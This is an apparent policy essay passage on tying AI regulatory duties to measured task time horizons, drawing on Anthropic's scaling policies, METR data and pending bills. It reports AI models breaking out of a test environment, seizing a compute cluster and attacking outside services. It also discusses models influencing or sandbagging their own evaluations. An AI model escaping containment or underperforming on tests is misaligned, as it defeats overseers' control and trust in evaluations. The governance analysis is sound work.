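The formula requires a value for H, but nobody has a good estimate for most dangers. For automated AI research, the proposal to halt development uses 333 hours, Kokotajlo's requirement for an automated coder corresponds to about 8,000 hours, and the pace of progress at Anthropic seems to have doubled at around 40 hours. Going from 40 to 8,000 hours takes 7.6 doublings, or more than two years at the current pace. The uncertainty about H is therefore much larger than the four months for measurement error or the six-month delay.

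H also has to be converted to the scale of the test, and the conversion depends on the type of work. Suppose a dangerous project takes an expert 167 hours. If it resembles the research at OpenAI, where Naam found horizons 33 times shorter than METR's trend implies, an agent would need a horizon of about 5,500 hours on METR's scale, and the trigger would be about 750 hours. In March, when the best measured horizon was 12 hours, Cotra thought agents already had horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified programming projects. If the dangerous project resembles those, an agent would need a horizon of at most 20 hours on METR's scale, and the trigger would be less than three hours. Hacking is probably closer to the second case, because success is easy to check.

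One response is to choose a value near the bottom of the plausible range. Suppose H for automated research is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 8,000 hours on a logarithmic scale, and triggering too late is ten times as bad as triggering too early. The value to guard against is then about 65 hours, which gives a trigger of about 9 hours after allowing for the usual error factor and a six-month delay. The middle of the range, about 570 hours, would give a trigger of 77 hours. The 9-hour trigger is defensible for light duties, but it would be hard to justify halting development on that basis, since the range is little more than a collection of guesses.

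It is more practical to start from the longest horizon that someone has given good reasons to consider safe. For autonomous replication and a tenfold research speed-up, that is METR's ceiling of 20 hours. If a developer's models could exceed it within the delay, the law could require other evidence of safety, such as tests of the specific danger or proof that safeguards work. If those tests show that the danger is still far off, the regulator can raise the trigger. A trigger set too early therefore does less harm, because the developer can show that it was too cautious.

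Painter suggests other triggers for when tests become too easy, including how much a company's staff use AI and reports of incidents. Usage figures could show that agents are taking over research even if no benchmark can measure their time horizon. Incident reports are less suitable as the only trigger because they arrive after something has gone wrong, but a serious incident involving a model below the time-horizon trigger would be a good reason to lower that trigger.

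## Obligations that increase with each horizon level

A graded rule adds duties as AI becomes more capable. It needs a measurable level, a duty that begins at that level, a party responsible for it, and a consequence if that party fails. In October 2024, five months before METR introduced the time horizon, Anthropic wrote the nearest precedent based on task length.

### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

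Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) included a checkpoint for models that could do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" on their own. Anthropic treated a model below this level as unable to automate AI research, so it could skip the harder tests of that ability. Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would run those tests, specify the safeguards that automated research would require, and publish an update on its progress. By then it also aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect model weights from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

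The checkpoint replaced the 2023 policy's automatic trigger for autonomous replication, because Anthropic had decided that replication skills at that level didn't call for stricter safeguards. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the company now left almost everything to be decided later, including the tests, the safeguards and the response to a bad result. The criticism is fair on enforcement. Anthropic had an officer responsible for the policy, but the company could change the rule whenever it liked, and nobody outside could penalize it for missing an aim.

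The level was also hard to measure. In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 42 real software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. The model solved 16.6 on average, short of the required half. It passed a second test, removing near-duplicate lines from a file, by succeeding in 15 of 46 attempts when 20% was enough, and Anthropic concluded that this test had become too easy to rule anything out. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 software problems, still just below the required half. But METR measured a horizon of 320 minutes for the same model, which on METR's typical curve means a 57% chance of completing a four-hour task. A law would therefore have to name the test as well as the number of hours.

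Anthropic's models probably passed the checkpoint between that release and February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. By then the main duty made no difference, because Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 nine months earlier because of biological risks. So nobody learned whether Anthropic would have improved its security in time on the basis of task length alone.

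Later that February, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold based on task length. A model now reaches the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic says this threshold has been hard to put into practice, and it revised the wording in April and July. It adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible, which nearly describes the checkpoint it had dropped.

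When tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, a law could require developers to act as though the model has it, an approach that Anthropic has used and that would work well in a law. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the company's thresholds for short research tasks, so, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on such a subjective judgment. Its 2024 policy had a more general version of this rule, under which Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

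### What existing laws and bills measure

Laws already in force mostly set their thresholds by the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue over $500 million.

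Several U.S. bills would instead respond to what a model does. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes two of those in the table. The table also includes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Its entry follows the magazine Reason's description of the act from that November.

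| Law or bill | Status | What brings a duty into effect | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | In force | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
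| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Internal use of frontier models, or a critical safety incident | Confidential risk reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced June 2026 | Among others, an internal model that has shown it can materially accelerate AI research | Report to the government |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026 | Superintelligence or a listed "precursor" trait | Prohibition |

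None of these triggers is based on task length. Such a trigger would fit most easily under the EU's act, because the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and benchmark results when deciding whether to designate it. The Commission can also add benchmarks without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

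The AI Incident Reporting Act comes close to setting a risk milestone. Unlike a compute threshold, it concerns what a model can do, but someone has to judge when acceleration has become "material". A ban on precursor traits has the same problem, but the stakes are much higher because a disputed judgment would decide whether a company could lawfully build its model. A time horizon could be evidence of autonomy in such a dispute, but it couldn't define superintelligence.

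In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law and argues that a duty to monitor something can't bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. Two of the four dangers in the proposal, self-improvement and loss of control, have no agreed measure. This is a good argument for including time horizons in a law, because METR already publishes them, but it is also an argument against including any horizon level beyond the range of METR's test.

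Fist and colleagues wrote their report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the U.S. government in July 2026 to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. They define pacing as a conditional rule under which the government would identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the rule would encourage it to move staff and computing power into spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

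They don't propose numerical thresholds. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. government's AI testing body, to develop them with companies and outside experts, on a budget of at least $84 million a year. They also want companies to publish how their internal models perform on long tasks, but they would leave this voluntary and reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection.

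Leaving the numbers to CAISI avoids writing a bad threshold into law, but it takes time. Fist and colleagues may overestimate how much time is left, because they cite the long-run doubling time of seven months. If METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is right, policymakers have about half as long.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is only an illustration of how duties could increase across the four bands. Training compute would determine which developers have to measure their models' time horizons, and their duties would then depend on the result.

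| Horizon band | Duty | Who is responsible | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | Report the horizon, how it was measured, and serious incidents | Developer | Fine, and the regulator treats the model as one band higher |
| A workday | Outside tests of hacking and automated research | Developer pays, independent evaluator tests | No release or wide internal use |
| A week | Protection of the weights, and oversight of how the company uses the model internally | A named executive, with a yearly outside audit | Limits on internal use |
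| A month | Prior approval for further training and for use in AI research | Developer makes the case, regulator decides | Halt until approval |

**Reporting at the one-hour level.** Reporting can warn others about misuse and loss of control, though it doesn't make a model safer. The evidence supports incident reports at this level, because the 2025 espionage campaign took place while the best models were in the hour band, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic chose to publish its findings. The case for reporting the horizon itself is weaker, since no known danger starts at an hour, but regulators could use a record of horizons to estimate how fast they are growing.

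A full METR evaluation would be a heavy burden for a small developer whose model has just reached a one-hour time horizon. For this reason, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that trail the leading developers, starts with cheap public benchmarks. It also calls for the developer to forecast, every three to six months, when its models will need fuller tests.

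**Outside tests at a workday.** Outside tests would reduce the risk that a developer releases a model without knowing how well it can attack networks or speed up AI research. Requiring them from a time horizon of eight hours fits the record on hacking, because the duty would have applied to Opus 4.6, just before Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step network attack. The tests should also cover replication, because Opus 4.6 could usually copy an AI onto a vulnerable server.

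The evidence on research also supports this level, because the acceleration at Anthropic probably began in the upper part of the workday band. The tests would need to include tasks much longer than a day. Anthropic estimated how long some of its research tests would take a human. Opus 4.5 passed several estimated at four to eight hours but did not pass a compiler task estimated at 40 hours. Painter warned in early 2025 that models might soon master even research tasks that take a person a full working day.

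**Security and internal oversight at a one-week horizon.** Protecting the weights reduces the risk that a criminal group or foreign state steals a model and removes its safeguards. Oversight of internal use is meant to catch a model that sabotages research or escapes, and to show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

Starting internal oversight at a week-long horizon is probably too late. Fist and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. They add that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Nobody has published those models' horizons, but the best public models were probably still in the workday band. Oversight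 of internal use should therefore start at the workday level, as the outside tests do.

The horizon level at which companies should have to protect their models from theft depends on the attacker. Anthropic's checkpoint called for protection against non-state thieves at two to eight hours, which still seems reasonable for models that can help with serious cyberattacks. Protection against states is much harder. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends it for the whole industry at the research threshold. In November, when the best reported horizon was around a work week, the company said it might be about to meet that threshold. The week band is a defensible deadline for protection against states, provided that companies start building it earlier.

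**Approval or a halt at a month.** This duty would address fully automated research, and AI that can replicate or stay hidden in a network for months without accomplices. It has the weakest evidence of the four duties, based on rough calculations of how long an AI could survive and on the proposal to halt at two months. Nobody has observed a danger that begins at 167 hours.

That is enough to justify making developers prove their case, but not an automatic halt. Approval would have to come before further training or internal use, because a company automates research internally and a check before public release would miss it. METR's template includes a version of this requirement. Before training a leading model further, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the next step won't cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party has to approve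 it.

A halt that applied to only one company might achieve little. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards. Painter describes an "escape clause" in early versions of such policies, which let a developer continue if it believed stopping would increase the overall risk, as long as it told the authorities how dangerous the situation had become. If a law covered every developer in a country, they could cite only foreign rivals as a reason to continue.

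### Two models that test the scheme

Suppose a company builds a coding agent with a 50-hour horizon and sells it for translating old programs into newer languages. The agent is in the week band, so the company must report, pay for outside tests, secure the weights and monitor internal use. If the tests show that the agent is poor at hacking and adds little to AI research, the company must still secure the weights and monitor internal use, although there is no longer much reason to.

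The agent may not belong in that band, because with an error factor of 2.3, its true horizon could be from 22 to 115 hours. The scheme would need a rule for whether to use the best estimate or the top of the range. The best estimate is easier to defend in court, but the top of the range is safer for duties that take a long time to fulfill.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a two-hour horizon and beat most virologists at solving laboratory problems. Under the scheme, the developer of such a model would only have to file reports. If later versions doubled their horizon every 3.6 months, outside tests would begin about seven months later, and those tests would cover hacking and AI research but not biology.

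Such a scheme would have treated Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alike, because they had similar horizons. On the checkpoint tests, Sonnet 4 solved 15.4 of the software problems, barely fewer than Opus 4, and also passed the other test. But in May 2025 Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its ASL-2 standard and Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that Opus 4 got the stricter safeguards because the company couldn't rule out that it would give people dangerous help with biological weapons.

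### One scale, a screen or separate triggers

The illustrative scheme puts all hazards on one scale. A lawmaker could instead use a long horizon only to trigger specific tests, whose results would determine the duties. A third design gives each hazard its own trigger, such as network attacks for hacking, and virology tests and trials with novices for biology.

| Design | 50-hour coding agent | 2-hour virology model | Main weakness |
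|---|---|---|---|
| One scale | All duties up to the week band, whatever it can do | Reports only | Misses dangers that don't require long tasks |
| Horizon as a screen | Specific tests, then only the duties its results call for | No biology test if the cutoff is above two hours | Everything depends on the cutoff |
| Separate triggers | Duties for research, and for hacking if it does well on those tests | Safeguards against biological misuse | Needs a sound test for every hazard on the list |

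A single scale is the easiest to understand and plan for. Painter has seen companies hire more security and safety staff after writing down which capabilities would require which safeguards, because leaders realized that security and safety work could one day delay a new model. But separate triggers would give companies the same warning, and Anthropic's policies have always had a separate threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

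Anthropic used its 2024 checkpoint as a screen only for automated research and replication. This was sensible because both depend on long chains of software work. Extending the screen to biology would exempt the model in the example from testing, and a cutoff low enough to catch that model would send nearly every new frontier model to testing.

Separate triggers handle both examples best, but they take more work. Some hazards have no good test, and good tests can become too easy within a year. A list of hazards can also leave out one that nobody has thought of. A horizon helps with unlisted hazards because a large jump in general ability is a reason to look for them.

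METR's template combines the second and third designs. A developer can stay under the light rules only if its model scores below a general ability threshold and below separate limits for biology, hacking and AI research, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Otherwise, the full evaluations begin, with different safeguards for each hazard. Adding a time horizon to the general threshold would send the 50-hour agent to full evaluation, and the biology limit would do the same for the two-hour model. The results for each hazard would then determine the heavier duties. The case for letting the horizon trigger a duty directly is strong only for automated research, where a regulator should also consider how fast the company's models are improving.

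### Harmless systems that do long tasks

If one scale sets all the duties, a developer could rightly object that an agent that translates code for a week faces heavy duties even though it threatens nobody. This objection is weaker if a long horizon leads first to testing, because a harmless system that does badly on the dangerous tasks can then avoid the heavier duties.

A company that builds a code translation product on someone else's model shouldn't have to repeat the tests, because the model's developer has already done them. A harmless use isn't a good reason to exempt the developer, because the same model might translate code for one customer and attack networks for another. The developer's tests have to cover what the model can do without the product's restrictions.

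### Developers who under-test

Rules that add obligations as a model's measured time horizon increases give developers a reason to seek a low score. A developer could lower the score by limiting the model's tokens, using poor agent software, or making little effort to find the best instructions.

This can also happen by accident. On one set of research tests, Opus 4 scored 0.355, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that it had tuned the instructions too closely to the older model. Experimental agent software more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on one research test. Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to find faults in the systems that were testing it. The company saw no significant danger in this case but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation.

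Independent testing is the best remedy if the evaluator can use the developer's strongest tools. METR's template requires testing to match the effort that a malicious user with the model's weights might make, including further training on harmful tasks. A law should also put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did, so that a missing or weak test moves the model up a band. Company records offer another check on test results. If staff routinely give an agent 30-hour projects and accept the results, a measured horizon of six hours needs explaining. These measures wouldn't reliably expose a model that deliberately does badly on tests, so the heaviest duties shouldn't depend on a single score.

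### Rules that take longer than a band

At the current doubling time, the best models cross each band in 7 to 11 months. The table shows how long this takes, in months, for METR's November estimate, the ends of its 95% interval and the long-run average.

| Doubling time | An hour to a workday | A workday to a week | A week to a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3.6 months | 11 | 8 | 7 |
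| 4.9 months | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| 7 months | 21 | 16 | 14 |

Observed progress is close to the second row. Time horizons took ten months to go from the hour band to the workday band, and about nine more to reach roughly a week.

Binding rules usually take longer than that. U.S. agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons for the final version. Khan mentions a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers. A one-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow to roughly 10,000 hours, or five working years, in that time.

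Lawmakers can avoid much of this delay by enacting all the duties at once, before any model reaches the upper bands. Each duty would then apply once a model is measured in its band, without a new rule. The thresholds could change by a published formula, much as tax brackets rise with inflation. The EU has a slower process for adjusting the AI Act's compute threshold. The Commission can change it without a new law, but the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Time horizons double once or twice in the time even this process takes.

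An agency that keeps revising its standards depends on the companies that understand the technology best. Khan warns that such an agency is always open to their influence, and regards public consultation as a protection against it. A formula set in advance leaves companies less to lobby over, though they would still dispute the measurements that go into it.

Speed matters most for the approval duty, because a regulator can't approve models it has no staff to examine. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. That default might be acceptable for a model in the workday band, but in the month band it would defeat the purpose of requiring approval. Making the developer wait instead would let an understaffed agency halt development by being slow. On the current trend, the best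 models reach 167 hours around July 2027, so if Congress passed a law requiring approval early that year, the agency would have a few months to hire people and choose its tests.
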